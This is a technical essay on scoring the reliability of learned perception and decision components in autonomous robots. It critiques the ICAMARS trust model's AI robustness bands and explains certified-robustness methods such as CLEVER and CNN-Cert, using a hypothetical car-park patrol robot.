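# Scoring the reliability of learned perception and decision models in autonomous robots

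## What it means to score a learned component

Autonomous robots, such as warehouse vehicles, underwater survey craft and self-driving cars, sense their surroundings and act in them with little or no human control. Much of their software now consists of learned components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it as rules. A perception model is a learned component that turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "person ahead". A decision model, or policy, turns observations into actions or plans.

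Whoever decides where an autonomous robot may work, and how fast, needs some idea of how well each part will do what its task requires. A trust score is a number or grade that reports this. *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (DiLuoffo and Michalson, 2021) looks for existing ways to compute trust scores and sorts them by level: the whole system, its hardware, its software, its supply chain, and a "cognitive/AI" level for the learned parts. A layered trust architecture scores each level and passes the scores to the other levels or combines them into a total for the robot. DiLuoffo's own architecture, from the same year, is the Internal Cognitive Assurance Model for Autonomous Robotic Systems (ICAMARS). "Cognitive" here refers to the robot's AI level, not to a person's trust in the robot. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska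 and Olejnik, 2019) uses "cognitive trust" differently, to mean one agent's subjective evaluation of another.

DiLuoffo and Michalson focused mainly on security against attackers. A learned component can also fail without an attacker, and the methods engineers use to score hardware and ordinary software work poorly for such failures.

### Why the existing scores do not fit

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes how civil aviation engineers give hardware a failure budget, a maximum probability of failure per flight or flight hour, and then verify that the part stays within it. For software, the prevailing standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They require a more rigorous development process when an error would have worse consequences, so that engineers find and correct errors before the aircraft flies. Neither treatment fits a learned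 component well. Once training has stopped, the component is as deterministic as any other program, so the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. But engineers cannot check it line by line against a specification, because no such specification exists.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers can state a component's safety requirements completely and verify each refinement of them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) challenges this assumption by asking what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian is. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and suggests that "person" may be closer to the actual intent. The dictionary definition excludes someone in a wheelchair, whom a robot must also avoid hitting. In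 practice, the training data serve as the specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls such data an implicit specification that lacks mathematical precision. A model can reproduce every training example correctly and still fail on a new image.

A learned component can fail with no bug in its code and no broken part. The car industry has a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"). Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) wrote a complete safety case for the learned component of a simulated emergency-braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They explain that a vehicle can meet the older standard against malfunctions and still be hazardous because it perceives its environment poorly.

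What changes from one occasion to the next is the input. Pai therefore defines a trained model's failure probability by going through all possible inputs, picking out the ones that the model gets wrong, and adding up how often those occur:

P(failure) = Σₓ wrong(x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and wrong(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is incorrect and 0 otherwise. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same quantity for classifiers and calls it the probability of misclassification per random input. The only randomness in the formula is in which input comes next, so the same model can have different failure probabilities at different sites. A hardware-style budget therefore makes sense for the model only if someone also states where its inputs come from.

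In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) says that safety-critical tasks need a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, and judges this impossible to achieve with AI components at present.

### Trust and trustworthiness

"Trust score" is a slightly unfortunate name. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude one party has towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. Both depend on context, since a person may trust someone with one task but not another. *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* (2021) points out that users can distrust a robot that meets the technical standards of reliability and trust one that doesn't. For example, a security guard who has watched a robot stop correctly every night for a month trusts it,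 but has learned almost nothing about how it behaves in fog.

A score meant to guide decisions has to reflect trustworthiness. MITRE's *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that people's trust in a system should not exceed its trustworthiness, and that the system's authority should match the competence it has demonstrated. It cites the precedent of twin-engined airliners, which regulators let fly further from the nearest diversion airport as confidence in their engines grows. The framework also holds that a machine's real competency exists whether or not anyone can measure it, so a trust score is an estimate that can be too high or too low.

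A learned component's score is useful for assessing a robot, but it seems wrong to read it as a verdict on the whole machine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots with learned models, makes the serious objection that trustworthiness is a property of the whole deployed system, not of any single model, component or benchmark result. It holds that any claim of trustworthiness covers only one system configuration, with its tasks, environment, authority and evidence. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) also urges roboticists to reason about the competence of the whole robot. Someone doing so still has to know how often the camera model fails, how it fails and under which conditions. The score becomes misleading when people use it to assess the whole robot without stating those conditions.

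### A patrol robot in a car park

This discussion of conditions uses a hypothetical example with invented numbers. A patrol robot drives round a car park at walking pace. Its camera feeds a perception model that must detect people in the robot's path. An *encounter* is one person entering the path, and the model misses an encounter if it fails to report the person in time for the robot to stop. In clear weather, the model misses 2% of encounters.

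The words "in clear weather" refer to part of the robot's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is designed to work. For this robot, the ODD might be one named car park, in daylight or under working lamps, in dry weather or rain, at no more than walking pace. An ODD lists what may happen but not how often. The operational profile, which is the p(x) in the formula above, gives the frequency of each kind of input or situation in actual use.

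Suppose the detector misses 2% of encounters in dry weather and 10% in rain. It misses 2.8% overall at a site where one encounter in ten happens in rain, and 5.2% where four in ten do, even though the detector is the same and both sites lie within the ODD. A test team that recorded only on fine afternoons would report 2%, less than half the true rate at the wetter site. No one can look up the operational profile for a camera, because it covers every image that might arrive. Dong and colleagues approximate it with a statistical density estimate from data collected in operation, so an error in that estimate becomes an error in the score.

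An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data the model was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. This boundary differs from that of the ODD, and Pai lists the two as separate requirements for a model's inputs. A man carrying a sheet of plasterboard across the car park at noon is inside the ODD, but he is also OOD if nothing like him appeared in training. Snow may be in-distribution because the developers included snowy pictures, but outside the ODD because the operator forbids patrols in snow. Being OOD does not guarantee a failure, and models also fail on ordinary inputs.

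Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on. It can be present from the first day, if the developers trained the model on another country's car parks, or develop gradually as people put on winter coats or the camera mount slips by a few degrees. Pai notes that gradual drift can change a model's miss probability over the long run, so whoever reports a figure needs to say how long they expect the inputs to stay stable.

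### Kinds of score

The 2% is a score from before deployment, calculated by counting encounters during a test period. It helps an owner decide whether to use the robot in the car park at all, but it stays the same all night whatever the weather. The robot's software computes other scores during operation, a new one for each image. If fog drifts in, that score should drop and the robot should slow down, because a good average from the test period doesn't protect a person standing in the fog.

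Scores also differ in how many inputs they cover, and a robustness score can cover one input or many. Robustness is how little a model's output degrades when something disturbs its input, such as a few raindrops on the lens. Dong and colleagues describe the usual evaluation, which takes one image, considers all the slightly altered versions within a small distance of it, and determines whether any of them, or what share of them, gets a different label. Because the result applies only to that image, they assess the whole model by combining many such results, weighted by the operational profile. Any average can hide important failures, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that high average task success may conceal rare but severe ones.

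Robustness also does not measure whether the stable answer is correct. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input, which is perfectly robust but quite unreliable. They therefore count only stability around the true label, a property called astuteness.

An uncertainty estimate indicates how likely the model is to be wrong about a given input. It is often a confidence figure attached to each answer, which is useful for decisions to the extent that the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a model's inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and can trigger a safe response when an answer is doubtful. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues for such monitors because models learn from examples, which makes it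 hard to determine where they work, and a robot should not act blindly on their outputs when safety is at stake.

For the patrol robot, an engineer who tests robustness wants to know whether raindrops would change the detector's answer. An engineer who studies uncertainty wants to know the probability that this particular "nobody there" is false. The monitor's designer has to decide whether the robot should brake now. A detector can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, it might give the same answer under noise but be wildly overconfident.

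### Frames, encounters and collisions

Even under fixed conditions, the score depends on what one counts. Suppose the robot's camera takes ten frames a second, and a person enters the path 1.2 seconds before the last moment to brake, which gives the detector twelve frames. The robot brakes if the detector finds the person in at least six of them. A shift lasts ten hours and includes 20 such encounters, so 50 shifts include 1,000 encounters and 18 million frames, of which 12,000 fall within the 1.2-second windows. There are no false alarms.

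| What one counts over 50 shifts | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct frames, out of all frames | 17,999,400 of 18,000,000 | 99.997% |
| Frames with a detection, out of frames with a person in the path | 11,400 of 12,000 | 95% |
| Missed encounters | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Collisions | 1 in 500 hours | 0.002 per hour |

The top figure is nearly worthless, since a detector that never reported anybody would still be right on 99.93% of frames. The 95% is better, but it does not determine the 2%. In this example, the detector misses 20 people in all twelve frames, perhaps because they are wearing dark coats against dark tarmac. These account for 240 of its 600 missed frames, and the other 360 are scattered across encounters in which it still finds the person. The same 600 misses could have led the robot to miss nobody if they had all been scattered, or 85 people if they had been concentrated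 seven to an encounter.

Most missed encounters do not end in a collision. Of the 20 people the detector misses, 17 step aside, a separate distance sensor stops the robot for two, and the robot hits one. In a car park with twice the foot traffic, the robot's hourly collision rate should roughly double, even though the detector is no worse. The robot can also hit someone it has correctly detected if its brakes are wet.

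Pai works through the same steps in reverse, from a safety target to a frame-level requirement. His example is a braking aid that reads "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxies. Under the safety assessment, it may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The detector gets twelve images and must find the sign in at least six. By the binomial formula, the miss rate per image can then be at most about 0.124, which Pai tightens to 0.1. At 0.1 the formula predicts about five missed signs in 100,000 operations, so a detector that misses the sign in one image out of ten seems to meet a fairly demanding target.

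The formula assumes that images are independent, but Pai concedes that successive frames of one scene are correlated. If all twelve images succeeded or failed together, the aircraft would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the allowance. He keeps the formula for setting requirements but rules it out for verifying them, for which engineers must use realistic, correlated sequences. That division is reasonable, but it means that a measured miss rate of 0.1 per image is weak evidence of how often the aircraft will miss a sign, until someone counts the signs it misses.

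Timing matters as much as the number of misses. In the driving scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), eight consecutive misses are harmless, but after nine the tracker, which carries objects over from frame to frame, drops a stopped car, and five more misses lead to a crash. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of pedestrian safety, counts a collision as avoided only if perception comes early enough for emergency braking and lasts at least three consecutive frames. A detection that comes just too late for braking still counts as a success in a frame-by-frame score, even though it can't prevent the collision.

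It also matters which objects the detector misses. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes a street scene from KITTI, a public driving dataset, in which a detector finds five of nine objects and makes no false detections. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 100%, and its recall, the share of objects it finds, is 55.6%. The paper's proposed safety score for the scene is zero, because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the vehicle might well kill. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) similarly criticizes the standard benchmarks, which measure how well a predicted box overlaps the real object and treat many kinds of error alike. Its proposed safety metric has at least been checked against an outside measure, the collision rate in simulations where the vehicle acts on what it detects.

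In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that safety cases for automated driving stated their safety requirements for the whole vehicle, but their evidence on perception covered only the component. They propose a template for the argument that has to connect the two. Scores for single frames also need to be connected to performance in operation. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) first scores a monitor on each sampled frame separately. Because the figures that matter in operation are different, it then counts false alarms per minute of driving and the share of collision episodes that the monitor flags from three seconds before the episode starts until it ends.

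## A layered trust model for robots and its score for AI

*Internal Cognitive Assurance Model for Autonomous Robotic Systems (ICAMARS)* (DiLuoffo, 2021) grew out of research on computer security. DiLuoffo began with the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a widely used software framework that lets a robot's programs exchange messages. Its security extensions encrypt those messages in transit, but DiLuoffo showed that an attacker who swapped in a modified encryption library or tampered with a configuration file could still take control of the data. Encrypting the messages left the rest of the robot exposed, so he looked for a way to rate the whole machine.

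For the survey, DiLuoffo and Michalson mapped a robot's parts onto their five levels, searched for published trust metrics, and matched these to the parts. They found plenty of writing on risk, safety and security, but each source covered only some of a robot's parts. The existing metrics also did not consistently account for losses, such as the damage an attack could do. The system level was particularly difficult, and several papers made it manageable by considering only a few components.

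They recommended one measure for each level and put all five on a scale from 0 to 1. In the dissertation, DiLuoffo divides each scale into bands:

| Level | Basis of the score | Lowest band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Security certification level, with its cost and duration | 0–0.40 | 0.9–1 |
| Hardware | Integrity of the chip or board design | 0–0.15 | 0.9–1 |
| Software | Impact of a potential weakness | 0–0.35 | 0.9–1 |
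| Supply chain | Supplier scorecard | 0–0.51 | 0.9–1 |
| AI | Distance from a "certified region" | 0–0.30 | 0.9–1 |

The system score uses the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. Assessing a product at the scheme's second level costs $100,000 to $170,000 and takes four to six months, while assessing one at the fifth costs up to $2 million and takes two to four years. The supplier score draws on the scorecards that large companies use to rate their vendors. For both scores, DiLuoffo could start from procedures that industry already followed, but he had no such procedure for AI.

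All five scores follow one general formula:

trust score = level value × damage × attacker's reward × likelihood of attack

The table gives the level value. The damage and reward figures come from two standards for scoring security weaknesses. Damage ranges from 1, for no potential loss, to 2, for catastrophic loss. The attacker's reward, called "perceived target value" in the standards, has three settings there (0.8, 1 and 1.2), and DiLuoffo added 0.6 and 0.4. He fixed the likelihood at 1 because he assumed that an adversary would always try.

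For simplicity, he also pairs the settings, so a high level value always goes with high damage and high reward. Many robots don't fit this pattern. For example, his tables have no row for a very robust detector in a small, slow robot that could hardly hurt anyone.

### The distance behind the AI score

The AI level concerns deliberate attacks on learned models. An attacker can poison the training data or alter the inputs to a trained model, such as by changing the text on a stop sign. An adversarial example is an input that is close to an ordinary one but makes the model produce a different output, sometimes one the attacker chose.

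The smallest change to an image that would alter the model's answer is hard to find exactly, but methods such as CLEVER and CNN-Cert estimate or prove a lower bound on its size. This bound defines a region around the image where the answer should stay the same, which DiLuoffo calls the certified region.

He measures distances with Minkowski's formula:

D(x, y) = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of the same pixel in two images, and p determines how the formula combines the differences. Suppose an attacker changes three pixels by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. With p = 1, the distance is the sum of the changes, 0.5. With p = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance, 0.3. As p goes to infinity, the distance approaches the largest change, 0.2. DiLuoffo does not specify p, so a supplier could report any of these figures for the same attack.

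The survey's metric for AI, R_m, is a distance of this kind. In DiLuoffo's diagram of concentric rings, the certified region is at the centre, and each ring further out stands for a weaker AI implementation. It is hard to see how to turn this diagram into a measurement. Minkowski's formula compares two points in the same space, such as two images with equal numbers of pixels. DiLuoffo lets x be the certified region and y the AI implementation, but a trained detector isn't a point in the space of images, so the formula can't compute a difference between x and y. An assessor would first have to choose an image to stand for the detector, and a different choice would give a different score. Each image also has its own certified region, and the formula includes no rule for combining the results from thousands of test images.

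DiLuoffo wants the supplier of an AI component to provide either its robustness results or the models and data that others need to run CLEVER or CNN-Cert. This is a sensible requirement for a buyer to impose, whatever formula the results go into.

### Recomputing the five bands

At the AI level, the general formula becomes:

AI score = D × damage × target value × likelihood of attack

DiLuoffo wrote a short MATLAB program to turn this into bands. The program generates its own 100 values of D, from 0.0001 to 0.9901 in steps of 0.01, rather than taking them from a model. It subtracts each value from 1, so that a short distance gives a high number. It then multiplies each of five pairs of damage and target values, from highest to lowest, by all 100 numbers, and rescales the 500 results so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1.

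On a graph, the results form five descending slopes, each of which starts at a peak. DiLuoffo interprets the peaks as distances from the lower bound and uses their heights for the bands. But every peak occurs at the same distance, 0.0001, because that is where each slope begins. The heights differ only because the damage and target values differ. Anyone can reproduce them without the program by multiplying each pair and dividing the product by the largest one, 2.4:

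| Band | Damage | Target value | Product | Product ÷ 2.4 | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.9–1 |
| Medium-high | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Low-medium | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.50–0.71 |
| Low | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.31–0.49 |
| None | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0–0.30 |

The program's rescaling also subtracts the smallest of the 500 results, but this moves the peaks by less than 0.002. The recomputed peaks of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.31 nearly equal the lower edges of the three middle bands, so those published edges seem to be the peaks themselves. The remaining edge, 0.9, is 10% below the top peak. DiLuoffo says that he extended every peak by 10% in both directions, but this would put the medium-high band at 0.66 to 0.80 instead of 0.72 to 0.89.

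The program does not include the likelihood of attack, which is consistent with fixing it at 1. But the dissertation also has a table of five likelihoods, from 0.2 to 1, which DiLuoffo aligns with the damage and target values. If he had used them, the peaks would have been 1, 0.58, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. A model with a score of 0.6 would then have been medium-high, rather than low-medium as in the published table.

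The bands aren't based on evidence about any learned model. That would be acceptable if they were only a convention, like the pass mark in an exam, but their edges come from figures for an attacker's motives and the damage an attack could do. It's not clear why those figures should determine how robust a model must be to rate as "high".

### What a high score would mean

Suppose the operator of the patrol robot had obtained a proper distance D for its person detector, and 1 − D was 0.8. At a site where an attack could do catastrophic damage and attackers were highly motivated, the score would be 0.8 × 2.4 ÷ 2.4 = 0.80, or medium-high. At a site with low potential damage and low target value, the same detector would score 0.8 × 0.75 ÷ 2.4 = 0.25, which is in the "none" band.

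The formula can also rank detectors in the wrong order. A poor detector, with 1 − D equal to 0.4, would score 0.40 at the dangerous site, while a much better one, with 1 − D equal to 0.9, would score only 0.28 at the quiet site. Even a perfect detector could not score above 0.17 at a site where nobody was motivated to attack and an attack could do no damage.

DiLuoffo had a reason to include the stakes, since one complaint in the survey was that existing metrics did not consistently include costs. Engineers also routinely demand more of a component when its failure would do more harm. But the damage an attack could do affects how robust the detector needs to be, not how robust it is. The paired settings make some sense as a description of a robot whose protection matches its stakes, but a reader can't tell which part of a single "AI robustness" figure describes the model and which part describes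 the threat.

The scale also changes direction. A rating of 1 is the lowest in the ring diagram, where it belongs farthest from the certified region, but it is the most robust in the dissertation's final table. An engineer who looked up the survey's R_m in that table would give the weakest model the best grade. DiLuoffo mentions the reversal and implements it in the program by subtracting the distance from 1, but his printed formula still multiplies by the distance.

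His explanations of the distance also conflict. When he introduces the formula, he writes that an attack closer to the certified region is harder to detect, which means higher risk. When he describes the network that uses the score, he writes that the closest distance is the most robust. Each statement makes sense on its own, because a smaller alteration is harder to notice and a defence that detects smaller alterations is better. But D can't stand for both the size of an attack and the sensitivity of a defence.

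I think much of this trouble comes from treating resistance to an alteration as the ability to detect it.

A certified region is evidence only of resistance to attacks, not of the ability to detect them. If someone wears a jacket with a pattern designed to fool the patrol robot, a resistant detector still reports a person, whether or not it flags the pattern. A separate alarm might flag the pattern as an attack while the detector reports an empty path. A larger distance is better for resistance because the answer stays correct under larger changes, but a smaller distance is better for detection because the alarm catches subtler changes. A robot's owner would therefore need a separate score for each.

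The software and system scores also have such faults. The software score starts from the impact a weakness would have, so its top band indicates the greatest harm. Yet DiLuoffo gives the highest software score to a robot he describes as well protected. His program for the system score assigns 0.2 to all five certification levels, so the result depends entirely on cost, duration, damage and target value.

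### How the scores pass through the robot

DiLuoffo combines the scores in a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities. Arrows run from each node to the nodes that depend on it, and a node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot's firmware, the software that starts the machine, has a 90% chance of deserving a high rating. The operating system deserves one with probability 0.9 if the firmware does and 0.2 if it does not, so its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. A finding about the operating system also changes the estimate for the firmware. If an engineer finds that the operating system does not deserve a high rating, the chance that the firmware deserves one falls from 90% to about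 53%.

ICAMARS passes two kinds of score up this chain. An assurance score reflects the quality of a layer's components and the security features in use. A reputation score is negative if errors have occurred while the layer was starting or running, and positive otherwise. The firmware layer combines ratings for the processor, circuit board and suppliers with features such as tamper protection and encrypted start-up. If the firmware's assurance score is adequate and no errors have occurred, the robot can load the operating system.

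The operating-system layer's assurance score combines the firmware's assurance and reputation with the layer's own features, such as checks for altered files. The cognitive layer uses this score to set its policy, and the accuracy layer depends on all three layers beneath it. Other groups of nodes cover maintenance and responses to attacks.

The name "cognitive layer" is misleading because the network's cognitive layer mostly supervises the machine's health and resources, whereas the survey's cognitive/AI level covers the learned parts of a robot. The network's layer checks that software updates and outside communications have the right protection, and helps decide what to do if a process behaves abnormally. The algorithms for navigation, locomotion and manipulation are in the accuracy layer, together with the sensors, motors and position control. The patrol robot's person detector would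 also belong there.

The AI score, however, enters the network in the cognitive layer. Along with the vendor's rating, it is a parent of the node for that layer's software image, the software package that the robot loads. DiLuoffo sets this node to "secure boot encrypted" when he runs the network. A detector's resistance to altered stop signs therefore affects the probability that a software package is encrypted, although the two are largely unrelated. He also describes the AI score as part of the accuracy layer, where it fits much better.

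The accuracy layer's reputation node comes closer to measuring performance. It records errors in the robot's position and movement, which later decisions can use. DiLuoffo also recommends several sensors of each type, since it would be hard for an attacker to fool them all at once. This redundancy helps if one camera breaks or someone tampers with it, but much less if two cameras send similar pictures of a man carrying plasterboard to the same detector, which fails to recognize him in both.

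### What DiLuoffo computed

A Bayesian network's results are only as reliable as its probability tables, which grow quickly with each added parent node. A node with four parents, each with five bands, needs probabilities for 625 combinations. DiLuoffo spent several rounds reducing the tables to a manageable size. He describes the values in them as empirical because he took them from standards and other known sources. But the standards provide ratings, not counts of how often robots with those ratings failed or resisted an attack.

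DiLuoffo's introductory example compares an Intel processor that has built-in security features with an open-source RISC-V chip from an overseas manufacturer. He rates the RISC-V chip low to medium for design and marginal for its supplier. When he enters these ratings, the network identifies the chip as the "other" type, and when he selects the Intel processor, it infers better design and a better supplier. He concludes that the Intel chip carries less risk. The network can't confirm this, because its tables already contained his judgment of the two chips.

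DiLuoffo reports detailed results for firmware. He fixed seven nodes, including a secure Intel processor, tamper protection and encrypted start-up, and found an 81.64% probability that firmware assurance was high. In a sensitivity analysis with the same evidence, the probability ranged from 0.001% to 92.96%, with a mean of 83.04%. These figures follow from his tables and do not measure the share of attacks that firmware with these features would withstand.

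DiLuoffo also ran the whole network once, with a high accuracy assurance score as the target. He fixed nine nodes: the seven from the firmware run, plus encrypted images for the operating system and the cognitive layer. He reports that the network reached the desired level. None of the nine nodes was the AI robustness score. Fixing a node also stops its parents from influencing later nodes through it, so the AI score could not affect the result through the cognitive layer's image. The run therefore shows how security features can raise the accuracy assurance score, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the robot would detect a person in its path.

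DiLuoffo based these calculations on a hypothetical version of the Knightscope K5, a commercial security robot. He assumed that it had many extra protections, including excellent suppliers, top scores at every level, and validated robustness for its navigation and object-recognition algorithms. He did not test a K5 or any other robot, or calculate an AI score for a trained model.

The measurements elsewhere in the dissertation are more solid. DiLuoffo timed ROS 2 messages with and without security, and found that full protection raised their average delay from 260 to 1,363 microseconds. He also acknowledges that the AI score belongs to a less mature area than the other measures. In 2021 it was reasonable to reserve a place for AI in a trust model before anyone knew quite what to put there, but it was a mistake to fill it with bands that look as well founded as the others.

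DiLuoffo describes the model as static, meaning it assesses a given configuration and doesn't follow events over time. His sketch of a dynamic version repeats a small network at successive time steps to model a defender who detects a threat, identifies it, and either counters it or suffers a breach. He chose the transition rates himself. The number of vulnerabilities the defender counters begins to rise over 1,000 steps, and the number of breaches begins to rise over longer runs. Because the sketch covers only attacks, it would not lower the patrol robot's score when fog rolled in.

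DiLuoffo and Michalson published their survey in the journal *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* in 2023. Searches for the survey's title and for "ICAMARS" found no later study that applies the model to a robot or tests its AI score, though a full citation search might find one.

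## Mathematical bounds on how far an input can change

CLEVER and CNN-Cert, the methods DiLuoffo identified for his AI score, are older than his architecture. Each produces a well-defined radius for one model and one input, CLEVER by sampling and CNN-Cert by proof.

### The smallest change that alters an answer

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "minimum adversarial distortion" for the size of the smallest alteration that turns an input into an adversarial example. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on this minimum. If someone fools the patrol robot's detector with an alteration of size 0.6, a cleverer attacker might succeed with 0.2. The robot's owner would rather have a lower bound, a size below which no alteration succeeds. A proven lower bound is called a certified radius.

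Any such radius depends on how one measures distance. Take a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 brightness values between 0 and 1. One alteration brightens every value by a single level out of 255, which nobody would notice. Another turns one black pixel white. Minkowski's formula gives these sizes for p = 1, 2 and infinity:

| Alteration | L1 (sum of changes) | L2 (straight-line distance) | L∞ (largest change) |
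|---|---|---|---|
| Every value, by one level | 590 | 1.52 | 0.004 |
| One pixel, black to white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The two changes are almost the same size in L2, but the white pixel is 255 times larger in L∞ and nearly 200 times smaller in L1.

### From steepness to a safe radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Let g be the winning class's lead over a rival, and let L be the fastest rate at which that lead can fall as the input changes. L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead. After a change of size d:

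remaining lead ≥ g − L · d

The remaining lead is positive whenever d is less than g/L, so no change smaller than g/L can flip the answer to that rival. With g = 2 and L = 4, the safe radius is 0.5. If there are several rivals, the engineer calculates a radius for each and uses the smallest.

L also depends on which distance measure is used. Suppose the lead falls by 2.4 for each unit of change in one pixel and by 3.2 for each unit in another. In L1, the attacker does best by changing only the more sensitive pixel, so L is 3.2 and the radius is 0.63. In L2, the two rates combine to √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4, which gives a radius of 0.5. In L∞, the attacker can change both pixels by the full amount, so L is 5.6 and the radius is 0.36.

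In a real network these rates, which together form the gradient, vary from one input to the next, so L has to be the largest value anywhere in the region under study. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid L, but Weng and colleagues note that the result is often very loose. Ten layers that can each double a change give L = 1,024 and a radius of 0.002, even if no input ever makes all ten double it at once. Weng and colleagues therefore look for the largest gradient within a distance R of the original input, and their guarantee extends no further than R.

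### How CLEVER estimates the radius

No one can check every point around a photograph, so Weng and colleagues sample. CLEVER stands for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness". For one image and one rival class, it works like this:

1. Pick 1,024 random points within distance R of the image and compute the size of the lead's gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 values, and repeat for 500 batches.
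3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, and take its upper end-point as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the lead g by this estimate. If the result exceeds R, report R.

The distribution comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the maxima of many independent samples behave. For a quantity with an upper limit, the reverse Weibull family provides an estimate of that limit. For example, if the steepest of the 512,000 sampled gradients were 3.8, the fitted curve might end at 4. With a lead of 2, the score would then be 0.5 instead of 0.53.

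Weng and colleagues tested the fit and found the maxima consistent with the distribution for nearly every image. This is reassuring about the gradients they sampled, but half a million points are very sparse in a space with 150,528 dimensions, and a narrow, steep region that no sample hits has no effect on the curve.

Weng and colleagues also compared the scores with real attacks. If a score were a true lower bound, no attack could succeed with a smaller change. In one comparison using L2, an attack succeeded with a smaller change for 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, and for 25% on Inception-v3. For those images, the supposedly safe region contained a known adversarial example, though Weng and colleagues point out that the differences between the scores and the attacks' changes were fairly small.

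Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to make the score fail completely. He put a staircase function in front of a network to round every brightness value to one of 255 steps. An ordinary digital photograph passes through unchanged because its values already lie on the steps, so the network is as easy to fool as before. But the function is flat except where it jumps from one step to the next, so the sampled gradients are zero, the estimate of L is zero, and the score takes its maximum value.

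The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the staircase's jumps with steep ramps, which the theory allows, and made them so narrow that random samples almost never land on one. He added that the same failure can happen by accident when a computer rounds tiny gradients to zero, and that CLEVER does not detect it. He concluded that an estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

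Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the method is for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore run the image through the staircase, then compute the gradient as if the staircase were absent. They tried this on a 121-layer network with two real transformations that hide gradients. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so hiding the gradients no longer raised the score.

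This is a good answer for staircases that the evaluator knows about, but the estimate is still not a bound. The failures on Inception-v3 also occurred without deliberate masking. CLEVER seems useful to a developer who wants to compare two designs. A buyer who receives only the score can't tell whether the model is robust or the sampling missed something.

### Proving a bound with straight lines

Certified methods compute a lower bound on the predicted class's lead in score over the other classes, and the bound holds for every permitted change to the input. CROWN computes it by bounding each neuron's activation function between two straight lines. CNN-Cert applies the same approach to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

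Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes to two brightness values, so both are 0 for the original image. Each neuron applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  
b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  
lead = 1.2 − a − b

Suppose an attacker can change each value by up to 0.35. The crudest method, interval arithmetic, treats the neurons separately. Neither a nor b can exceed 0.7, so the lead can't fall below 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2. Because this limit is negative, it doesn't prove that the lead stays positive. But the two neurons can't both reach 0.7 at once, since a reaches it only when x₂ is 0.35 and b only when x₂ is −0.35.

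Linear bounds keep track of this connection. When a ReLU's input lies between −0.7 and 0.7, its output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. This gives:

a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.35  
b ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.35

Adding these bounds cancels x₂, so a + b is at most x₁ + 0.7, which can't exceed 1.05. The lead is therefore at least 0.15, so no permitted change flips the answer. For a deeper network, CROWN bounds each ReLU with one line above it and one below, then works backwards through the layers until the bound depends only on the input.

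| Largest change to each value | Interval bound on the lead | Linear bound on the lead | True lowest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
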